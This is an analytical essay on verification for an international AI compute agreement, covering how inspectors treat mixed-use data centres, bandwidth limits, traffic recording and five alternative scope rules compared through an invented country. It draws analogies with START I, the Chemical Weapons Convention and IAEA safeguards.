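An inventory of chips and buildings will include many sites that are hard to classify. A cloud company may keep a hall of AI chips next to halls of ordinary servers, and a bank may state that its data centre holds no AI chips. Inspectors need to know how much of the cloud company's building they may enter, and what the bank must show them before they can exclude its data centre from further inspection.

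### Four ways to treat a mixed-use site

Suppose a 20 MW building has four halls of equal size. One holds about 3,000 H100s. The other three hold about 75,000 CPUs, which run websites and databases for hundreds of customers. An agreement could treat this building in four ways.

| Treatment | What inspectors have to do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole building | Monitor all four halls | Hundreds of unrelated customers come under inspection |
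| Cover only the AI hall | Monitor 3,000 chips | The owner could add chips in the other halls |
| Exempt halls after a check | Confirm that they hold no AI chips, and return from time to time | The result goes out of date |
| Require the AI chips to move | Supervise the move and confirm that no chips remain | The owner has to find and pay for space elsewhere |

Covering only the AI hall is risky because the other three halls have 15 MW of power, enough to run between 8,800 and 12,500 H100s. The owner could therefore roughly quadruple the site's AI capacity within the same building. In practice, partial coverage and exemption are combined, so inspectors monitor the AI hall and occasionally check the other halls.

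Scher and Thiergart would exclude sites with no AI chips, and possibly those with only a few, once inspectors had confirmed the owner's report in person. Excluding sites with a few chips has become riskier as developers have learned to link small sites in one training run.

An agreement also needs a default for halls whose contents are in doubt. START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear weapons, had one for cruise missiles carried by bombers. Under the text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a long-range conventional missile counted as nuclear unless the other side could distinguish it from a nuclear one. By the same logic, a hall would count as an AI hall until its owner showed otherwise.

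### The separation clause

The MIRI draft leans towards moving the chips. In declared facilities, states would try to keep AI chips apart from "non-ancillary non-AI computer hardware". The draft doesn't define "ancillary", but the word presumably refers to equipment that AI chips need to work. An eight-chip H100 server contains two CPUs, so no AI hall is free of ordinary processors. Storage for training data is plainly ancillary too. A shop's customer database that runs beside its customer-service chatbot is harder to classify.

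Under the clause written by Scher and colleagues, states would "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with unrelated machines, because the other machines could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. For example, a meter on the building's power supply would measure both kinds of machine together. The clause does not prohibit mixed sites, and their notes call the separation "not strictly necessary". AI chips often share buildings with other hardware today, and moving them might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

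Separation would reduce performance only slightly. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so putting a chatbot's chips 100 kilometres from its database adds about one millisecond to each exchange between them. By comparison, a chatbot that writes 10 tokens a second takes 100 milliseconds per token. The main expenses would be new space, a new power supply and the interruption. A separate building on the same campus, with its own meter and entrances, would cost less and still give inspectors most of the benefit.

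As a precedent, the draft's notes cite a START I rule that kept space-launch sites away from intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) bases. The rule is in Article IV, not Article III as the notes state. A missile that can carry a satellite can also carry a warhead, much as a chip that runs a chatbot can also train a model. According to the US State Department text, each side could have at most five sites that launched satellites on such missiles, with at most 20 launchers in total. These sites had to be at least 100 kilometres from ICBM bases.

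Scher and colleagues write that this separation made monitoring easier. An American article-by-article analysis of START I, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a different reason for the limits on launch sites. Both sides accepted that launching satellites on old missiles was sensible and economical, but neither wanted the other to stockpile missiles that it could quickly turn back into weapons. Inspectors did not visit the launch sites, and the treaty relied instead on keeping them few and small.

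An AI agreement could copy this by letting each state keep a few mixed sites with a fixed number of chips at each. The numbers would have to be very small if nobody monitored the chips, because 3,000 H100s at half speed would reach the MIRI draft's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days.

The START I rule also had a loophole. In 2005, Russia was planning space launches from its ICBM site at Dombarovsky. *Dombarovsky and START I* (2005), published on a website about Russian nuclear forces, confirmed that the treaty prohibited any overlap between ICBM sites and space launch facilities. But it suggested that Russia could get around this by stretching the definition of a "space launch facility", since such a facility could be very small. The launches began in 2006, while the treaty was still in force. A data centre operator could similarly call one locked room a facility, so a separation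 clause has to specify whether it applies to rooms, buildings or whole campuses.

### How to check that a site holds no AI chips

A site owner who can't promise that ordinary servers run no AI software could still promise that the site holds no covered chips, or fewer than the agreement's limit. Inspectors could check that promise in five steps.

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
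| Floor plans | Where the rooms, power lines and cooling pipes are | What the rooms contain, and any room missing from the plans |
| Hardware inventory | What the owner says is there | Machines left off the list |
| Visual inspection | What is in the racks that inspectors open | Everything in the other racks |
| Power and cooling capacity | The most AI chips the site could run | Small clusters, and AI chips that have replaced ordinary servers |
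| Repeat visits | Whether the earlier findings still hold | What happens between visits |

Inspectors can check the floor plans by measuring the halls and comparing the total with the building's outside dimensions. They can also trace the cables from the substation and the pipes from the cooling plant. If a heavy cable runs behind a wall, they would have good reason to ask what is there.

The inventory should list every server by model and serial number. At a colocation site, tenants would have to file their own lists, since the landlord may not know what they have installed. An owner can leave an AI server off the list, but if inspectors later find it, they can show that the declaration was false without proving what the server was for.

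START I handled the rocket motors of mobile missiles in a similar way. According to FAS, inspectors did not routinely inspect the places where a state was allowed to keep loose motors. They looked for motors at other sites, where a single motor would prove a violation. Under an equivalent rule for AI, one covered server in an exempt hall would be a breach.

An eight-chip H100 server is easy to spot during the visual inspection. It is about 36 centimetres tall, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kW. A single AI card is much easier to overlook because it fits inside an ordinary server, so inspectors would have to open some cases. The number of racks they need to check depends on the size of the cluster they are trying to rule out. The next table assumes a site with 2,000 racks, where the owner has hidden one eight-chip server in each of several racks.

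| Hidden H100s | Racks that contain them | Racks to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1,550 |
| 260 | 33 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 46 |

Inspectors would have to search most of the building to find 16 chips, the draft's limit. If they were looking for 260, the number that could reach the draft's cap in 90 days, they could finish in a few days. In either case, they should choose which racks to inspect after they arrive, so that the owner can't prepare.

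Power readings can rule out a large cluster but not a small one. Sixteen H100s need about 27 kW, or 0.14 per cent of the power of a 20 MW site. A meter with an error of 1 per cent could miss 120 to 170 H100s, and an owner could hide more by switching off ordinary servers to free up power. Limits on individual racks are more informative. If a rack's power supply can't deliver more than 5 kW, the rack can't run an eight-chip H100 server at full speed. A hall without liquid cooling can't hold the densest new racks, but it could still hold air-cooled H100s.

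The site could change as soon as the inspectors leave. If they make surprise visits at random times, averaging one a year, there is a 22 per cent chance that they will come during the 90 days that a hidden cluster of 260 H100s needs. The chance rises to 63 per cent with four visits a year and 95 per cent with twelve, but the inspectors would find the cluster only if they opened the right racks.

Cameras and seals can monitor a site between visits more cheaply. A camera at the loading dock would record new servers arriving, and a seal on the door of an empty hall would show whether anyone had gone in. Nuclear inspectors already use more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues.

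### AI chips that do only permitted work

Visits are not enough for a site with AI chips above the limit, even if its operator declares that the chips do only permitted work. Someone also has to monitor what the chips are doing, because the operator could make that declaration false in minutes by loading different software, and the racks would look exactly the same. A declaration that a site has no AI chips, by contrast, stays true until somebody brings chips in.

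START I's negotiators faced a similar problem with missile silos used to train crews. According to an analysis published by FAS, even very intrusive inspections could not have shown whether a training silo could launch a missile. The treaty therefore allowed training silos to have that ability but banned real missiles from them. States that want short inspections have the same reason to keep AI chips out of a site.

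Chips that stay switched off are an intermediate case. Under the MIRI draft, owners must turn off AI hardware if inspectors can't get enough assurance about its use, and inspectors then confirm that it stays off. A power meter makes this simple to check, but the owner gets no use from the chips.

Scher and colleagues expect it to be much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work. An operator that only runs finished models might therefore qualify for lighter treatment by making large-scale training impractical on its chips, or by keeping records that prove no such training happened.

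### Limiting a site's bandwidth

Scher and Thiergart propose slow links between groups of 128 closely connected chips. Their proposal depends on how much more data chips must exchange during training than when answering users in text. They estimated the difference for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, running on H100s.

| Traffic in each direction for one group | Rate |
|---|---|
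| Conventional training | 131 gigabytes a second |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13 megabytes a second |
| Their suggested limit | 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) |
| Answering users in text | 85 kilobytes a second |

In conventional training, each group would have to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator exchanges results 100 times less often and compresses them 100-fold. Training would still need about 100 times more bandwidth than the limit allows, while text for users would fit within the limit.

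The later Covenant-72B run suggests a smaller margin. Its groups of eight chips uploaded data at up to 110 megabits a second and spent about 5.5 per cent of the time waiting. If slow uploads caused all of that waiting, a 1-megabit limit would have made the waiting 110 times as long and the whole run about seven times as long, which a patient government might accept. Groups of 128 chips would lose more time because they would finish their calculations sooner and then have to wait.

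The limit also causes practical problems. Images and video would often exceed it. Loading the Llama model over such a slow link would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that occasionally allows a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. A violator could use those periods to exchange training results, unless the switch let data in but not out. A hidden transmitter with the speed of a 5G phone could also carry enough data for linked training, so each group might need a metal enclosure to block radio signals.

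Slow links between groups don't prevent training within a single group. At half speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, so groups of that size are too large for the MIRI draft's cap. They would suit a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which one group would take 250 years to reach. Under the lower cap, the groups would have to shrink to about 16 chips, which could still run a model like DeepSeek-V3, but less efficiently than larger groups.

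### Recording network traffic

An operator that needs fast links could instead record what passes over them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published online, describes a system with five main steps:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic to and from the AI servers.
2. The devices turn each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Only the hash goes to the foreign verifier.
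3. The operator stores the full record on site.
4. The verifier later picks some stretches at random, and the operator feeds those records into a secure computer with no outside connection.
5. The computer checks the records, partly by repeating the work, and gives the verifier only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

Random checks work well if a violation takes up many stretches of traffic. If one stretch in 10,000 contains forbidden work, checking 30,000 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A state can keep its cheating secret only if it escapes every check. However, a hash may fail to match because of a hardware fault, so the parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches. Otherwise, a state could blame its cheating on a malfunction, or a real malfunction could be mistaken for cheating and wreck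 the agreement.

The recording devices can't detect chips that someone has connected to a separate network, so the design in the system overview also relies on guards, cameras, occasional wiring inspections, and sensors that pick up suspicious radio or sound signals. A site that records its traffic would still need a reliable count of its chips.

Limiting bandwidth would make recording traffic much cheaper. At 125 kilobytes a second in each direction, a year of traffic between one group and the outside world would take up about 8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A 400-gigabit-per-second link running at full speed would carry more than 4,000 terabytes a day.

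Slower links are closer to being ready than recording systems. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated bandwidth limits as highly feasible within two years, since existing network equipment would need only small changes. The hard part is ensuring that no other connection exists. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies for monitoring chips had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that cheats could probably get around devices attached to the chips until researchers had made substantial progress. The system described in the system overview is meant to be quick to install and to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. But the overview presents it as a design for experts to criticise before anyone tests it in a laboratory. In 2026 a negotiator could reasonably have written slower links into an agreement, but relying on the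 recording system would have been risky.

### How inspectors treat ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has long applied to sites that are probably innocent, because many ordinary chemical plants could make ingredients for weapons. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains that the Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, based roughly on their commercial use and their relevance to warfare. Plants that make other organic chemicals are also subject to inspection because their equipment is versatile.

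Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the more dangerous the chemical, the less of it a plant can make before inspectors may visit. *Thresholds*, published by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), gives the inspection threshold as 10 kilograms a year for one Schedule 2 chemical and 1 or 10 tonnes for the others in that schedule. The threshold is 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and ordinary plants.

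The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex Part IX* sets the rules for ordinary chemical plants. States must declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year, unless it made only explosives or hydrocarbons. They must also declare plants that made more than 30 tonnes of an organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common elements in chemical weapons, but these plants are open to routine inspection only above 200 tonnes. An AI agreement could similarly require declarations for many general-purpose data centres and send inspectors only to the larger ones.

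The visits are also light. Inspectors choose sites by a weighted random draw, give at least 120 hours' notice and stay for no more than 24 hours unless the state agrees to an extension. No plant receives more than two of these inspections a year. Each state also has an annual limit, which covers Schedule 3 plants as well:

maximum visits = 3 + 5 per cent of declared sites, or 20 if that is lower.

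A state with 100 declared sites would receive at most 8 visits a year, and a state with 1,000 would receive at most 20. In the larger state, inspectors would visit the average site once in 50 years, which is far too seldom to catch a 90-day training run at a data centre. START I avoided this problem with missile depots by limiting each side to 50 storage and repair sites. According to FAS, a fixed quota of inspections would have meant little if a state could declare as many sites as it liked. No government could limit its ordinary data centres in this way, so governments would have to accept more visits or more cameras.

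Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary chemical plants partly to verify the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few uses other than as weapons. They can take samples, and the OPCW's *OCPF PIB guidelines* include waste analysis among the records that help to show that a plant has no undeclared scheduled chemicals. Unlike chemical production, an AI server leaves no residue once it is removed. The 33 servers that hold 260 H100s weigh about 4 tonnes and would fit in one lorry, so an owner with five days' notice could easily remove them. Checks on data centres therefore need much shorter notice, or a trustworthy record of what has gone in and out.

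### Customers' data, trade secrets and classified sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for protecting secrets during an inspection, known as managed access. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex Part X* sets out these rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand when it suspects another of cheating. States can also use managed access during routine visits to ordinary plants. They may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let only one inspector into a sensitive area. They may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all.

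In return, the state has to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will work, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

These rules would need changes for data centres. Covering the computers at a chemical plant protects secrets without hiding the chemicals, but in a data centre the computers are what the inspectors have come to see. A defence ministry that covered a rack could instead offer a power reading from the rack's supply cable. A reading of 3 kW would rule out an eight-chip H100 server running at full speed, but not one that was idle or slowed down. The ministry could then uncover the back panels of a few racks that the inspectors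 choose. During a challenge inspection, the Convention's inspectors can examine vehicles leaving the site, except for the staff's own cars. An AI agreement would have to drop that exception, because a car could carry dozens of AI chips.

Checking that a site has no AI chips puts little customer data at risk. Inspectors need to see the hardware, which they can do with every screen switched off. They would still learn which companies rent space and roughly how much equipment each has, though the owner could hide the companies' names by covering the labels.

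Monitoring the use of AI chips is more intrusive. Recorded traffic could include customers' questions and documents, as well as a company's model parameters. In the system overview's design, none of this leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The operator would still have to keep customers' data for later checks, perhaps for longer than the customers would like or privacy law would normally allow.

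Classified sites are the hardest to include. The MIRI draft allows different methods for different sites, so a sensitive one could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. They admit that special treatment for these sites could weaken support for the agreement if other parties saw it as unfair. Measuring a site's power, heat and network traffic from outside would give some clues, but they think reasonable assurance would probably require cameras, inspectors or devices inside.

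A government could reduce the conflict by keeping AI chips out of its most secret data centres. It would then have to prove only that the chips were absent, which it could do without revealing what the other computers were for. Military AI would have to run at sites where the government could tolerate some monitoring of how the chips were used. Governments may refuse this. The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers little evidence about how managed access would work at a rival's military site, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

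## One country under five scope rules

Chip definitions, size limits and inventories work together, so scope rules are easiest to compare when several are applied to the same hardware. This example uses an invented country with 660,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 4 per cent of the roughly 18 million that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That is fewer than the 1.1 million at Colossus 2, a single American site.

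| Type of place | Number | H100-equivalents at each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specialised sites | 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Mixed-use sites | 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Small clusters | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Sets of 16 or fewer | At least 2,500 | Up to 16 | 40,000 |
| General-purpose sites | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The AI-specialised, mixed-use and general-purpose sites each use more than 5 MW, and a small cluster uses less than 0.2 MW. For the first four rules below, we assume that the government declares everything it should. For the last, we assume that inspectors know how many chips the country has but can't locate a tenth of them.

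| Scope rule | Sites covered | Reach | H100-equivalents left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. All sites above 5 MW | 325, of which 300 hold no AI chips | 91% | 60,000 |
| B. AI-specialised sites only | 5 | 76% | 160,000 |
| C. Sites with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents | 25 | 91% | 60,000 |
| D. Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 225 | 94% | 40,000 |
| E. A register of every chip | No fixed number | 90% | 66,000 |

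The 5 MW rule covers exactly the same chips as the 1,000-chip rule but includes 13 times as many sites. Extending coverage from AI-specialised sites to mixed-use ones adds 20 sites and raises the share of chips covered by 15 percentage points. Lowering the limit from 1,000 chips to 16 adds another 200 sites but raises the share by only 3 points.

These results depend on leaving server CPUs out of the count. If they were included, each of the 300 general-purpose sites would add at least about 500 H100-equivalents. Rule D would then cover 525 sites instead of 225, and the reach of rule B would fall to 62 per cent or less.

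### What a cheat could do with the rest

Suppose the agreement caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP. If chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed, the 160,000 H100-equivalents outside rule B could together reach the cap in

10²⁶ ÷ (160,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 18 days. The next table gives the same calculation for each rule, first with all the uncovered chips working as one cluster, then with only the largest uncovered site.

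| Scope rule | All uncovered chips pooled | Largest single uncovered site |
|---|---|---|
| A. Above 5 MW | 49 days | 80 years |
| B. AI-specialised only | 18 days | 1.6 years |
| C. At least 1,000 | 49 days | 80 years |
| D. Above 16 | 73 days | 500 years |
| E. Chip register | 44 days | Unknown, but 44 days if the missing chips are all together |

Pooling gives an upper bound on what a cheater could do. It assumes that every owner gives up every chip for the whole period, that all the chips can work on one model, and that the distance between them doesn't reduce performance. How much less a cheater could do in practice depends on the rule.

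Under rule B, a determined government could come close to the pooled figure. It could take over the 20 mixed-use sites, which hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, and finish the run in 29 days if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. With the 1.8-fold loss estimated earlier for 20 sites, the run would take about 53 days.

Under rules A and C, the largest uncovered group is the 200 small clusters. Together they would need 146 days for the run if linking them caused no loss. Extending the same estimate to 200 sites gives a 2.8-fold loss and a run of about 410 days, though nobody has tested linked training on that scale.

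The sets of 16 are even harder to use. A developer would need at least 2,500 of them, and if each had to hold a full copy of the model, the model could have at most 80 billion parameters. Using 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that small would require about 208 trillion tokens, roughly 190 times as many as Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet. A larger model would normally be a better use of that much computation. The clusters of 100 avoid this problem because each has enough memory to train a model of about 500 billion parameters.

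A government could avoid these problems by moving the chips into one building. That would bring the time back to the pooled figure, but 40,000 H100s need about 48 MW, and 60,000 need about 72 MW. Satellites would have a good chance of finding an undeclared site that large.

### Why 90 per cent can mean different things

Rules A, C and E each cover 90 or 91 per cent of the country's capacity. Under A and C, the rest is in scattered clusters of known maximum size, and the largest would take 80 years to break the cap. Under E, the rest could be a single hidden site with 66,000 chips, which might break the cap in six weeks.

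The country's total number of chips also matters. If it had ten times as many in the same proportions, rule C would still cover 91 per cent, but the uncovered chips could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in five days.

Reach also doesn't measure how well inspectors check the machines they cover. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The 600,000 H100-equivalents covered by rule C provide 5.3 billion hours a year, so a forbidden run of that size would use 1.3 per cent of them. If inspectors could account for only 98 per cent of those hours, a state could break the cap without using any uncovered hardware.

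The register looks worse than rule C in the first comparison partly because it is the only rule with an enforcement failure built in. If the government also hid a tenth of the chips that each of the other rules covers, the pooled times would fall:

| Scope rule | Uncovered or hidden H100-equivalents | Pooled time |
|---|---|---|
| A or C | 120,000 | 24 days |
| B | 210,000 | 14 days |
| D | 102,000 | 29 days |
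| E | 66,000 | 44 days |

On this assumption the register does best, because it is the only rule that doesn't deliberately exclude any chips. But the assumption favors the register. Hiding a tenth of the chips under rule B would mean concealing 50,000 chips at the country's five largest and most conspicuous sites, which is probably harder than losing track of the same number in sales records.

### How much inspection each rule needs

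The best real comparison is with the IAEA's nuclear inspections, which the agency calls safeguards. It carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2024 it visited more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

The most recent full figures for staff and field time come from an IAEA summary for 2023, which lists 848 safeguards staff and 14,302 days in the field. Most of the staff are not inspectors. An undated IAEA brochure describes a core group of just over 275 inspectors, supported by technical and analytical divisions.

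The 2023 summary also lists 1,367 facilities and locations, 3,136 field verifications, and spending of €162 million from the regular budget plus €28 million in extra contributions. Dividing these totals by the number of facilities gives an average of 2.3 verifications, 10.5 field days and €139,000 per facility. If data centres needed the same effort, the invented country would need:

| Scope rule | Sites | As a share of the IAEA's 2023 total | Field days a year | Cost a year |
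|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Above 5 MW | 325 | 24% | 3,400 | €45 million |
| B. AI-specialised only | 5 | 0.4% | 52 | €0.7 million |
| C. At least 1,000 | 25 | 1.8% | 260 | €3.5 million |
| D. Above 16 | 225 | 16% | 2,350 | €31 million |

The register doesn't fit in this table because the amount of work depends on how inspectors check it. A full count would require visiting at least 2,725 places, about twice as many as the IAEA covers worldwide. A random sample of 3,500 chips would estimate the missing share to within about one percentage point and require visiting roughly 310 places. That is nearly as many as under rule A, but all of them would be places that are supposed to have AI chips. The sample would not show where the missing chips had gone.

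If the 18 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were spread in the same way as in this country, there would be about 27 such countries. Rule C would then cover about 680 sites, half as many as the IAEA visits, while rule D would cover about 6,100 and rule A about 8,900. An inspectorate for rule C would be similar in size to existing ones. Rules A and D would need an inspectorate several times larger than the IAEA's unless most visits were very light.

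Light visits would be reasonable at many of the sites. The IAEA also varies its effort. Its analysts estimate how long a state would take to complete each possible route to a weapon, and classify the route as near-term (two years or less), medium-term (two to five years) or long-term (five years or more). Shorter routes and those using more sensitive material get more frequent and intensive checks, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

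By the same method, a 5,000-chip site is near-term for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, since it would take 1.6 years to reach the cap, and a 100-chip cluster is very long-term. If inspectors spent the IAEA's average effort on the 25 large sites but only two field days a year on each small cluster or general-purpose site, rule A would still take more field days than rule D, about 860 compared with 660. Inspectors would spend 600 of those 860 days confirming that sites had no AI chips.

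The largest sites could need far more inspection than the average. Stationing four inspectors at each of the five AI-specialised sites every day of the year would take 7,300 field days, half the IAEA's worldwide total for 2023. Every rule that lists sites covers those five, so these days would be added under each of them. The choice between those rules would then affect the total much less, with rule A taking only about 11 per cent more field days than rule B. Negotiators who expect close monitoring of the largest sites would therefore save less of inspectors' time by narrowing the scope than the number of sites suggests.

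Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. 660,000 H100s would cost around $20 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, and even rule A's €45 million a year is a fraction of 1 per cent of that. Baker (2023) roughly estimated in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the direct costs of verification, including interruptions to the sites, would be lower than or about the same as those states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate is for compute-intensive AI development in data centres and depends on ordinary commercial chips offering no loophole, so it would not apply to a rule that sent inspectors to 2,500 offices and laboratories.

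An AI inspectorate would still need its own funding. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification €171.4 million for 2026, or 39 per cent of the operational regular budget. Member states froze the overall budget in cash terms, rejecting a proposal to raise it in line with prices. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA's safeguards department describes a growing workload and strained budgets, so it has little spare capacity to lend.

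A government that could easily pay for rule A's inspections of 300 general-purpose sites might still refuse them to protect secrets.

### Which rule suits which aim

| Aim and main assumption | Best rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who is training the largest models, with owners who report honestly | B | Five sites hold 76% of capacity |
| Enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP when the state may link known mixed-use sites | C | It covers those sites without adding 300 irrelevant ones |
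| Enforce the same cap when the state may move chips into ordinary buildings | A | Inspectors can enter the general-purpose sites |
| Enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP when small owners don't cooperate | D | An uncovered set of 16 needs five years |
| Account for all AI capacity, with reliable production and sales records | E | It includes even the smallest sets |

Rule B works for a reporting duty because developers who are free to train large models normally use a few large data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect this to change under a ban, because anyone still attempting a large training run would have a reason to spread it out and hide it. A list of AI campuses that looks adequate before an agreement could therefore miss the sites used for such runs once it is in force.

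Owners can also avoid rule C by splitting their clusters. Each 5,000-chip site could become six sites of about 833 chips, all below the limit. If all 20 mixed-use owners did this, the rule's reach would fall from 91 to 76 per cent, the same as rule B's. If the new sites used less than 5 MW each, rule A would not cover them either. Each owner would have to split its chips into 313 separate sets to escape rule D, which would be much harder to arrange and conceal.

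Rule A is worth its extra cost only if the main danger is chips in buildings that are supposed to have none. Suppose the government smuggles in 30,000 H100s and hides 3,000 in each of ten general-purpose sites. Together, the chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 97 days if linking the sites caused no loss, or in about 150 days with the estimated loss. Rule A gives inspectors a routine reason to visit those sites, which rule C does not, although a visit could still miss the chips. Occasional checks on exempt sites would give rule C some of the same protection.

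Scher and colleagues propose a lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which changes the ranking because a violator can reach it in a hundredth of the time. A mixed-use site that rule B leaves out could finish such a run in six days. A 100-chip cluster that rules A and C leave out would need under ten months, which makes it a near-term route in the IAEA's terms. Rule D is the only one that raises the time for a single uncovered site to five years, and only if the small sets do not work together. Ten sets of 16 chips together would need six months, or a little over nine with the estimated loss.

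If the agreement also limits inference, the pooled figures represent usable capacity rather than an upper bound, because separate clusters can each run their own copy of a model without exchanging data. If every 16 H100s serve about 2,000 conversations at once, as with DeepSeek-V3, the chips outside rule D could serve about 5 million, and those outside rule B about 20 million. A rule based on cluster size does little to limit this use, whereas a register at least shows how much capacity exists.

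How well the register works depends almost entirely on the share of chips that inspectors can't find. About 8,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so inspectors would have to locate 98.8 per cent of the country's stock to rule out a hidden run of that size. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, about 80 H100-equivalents would be enough to reach it in a year, and inspectors would have to locate 99.99 per cent.
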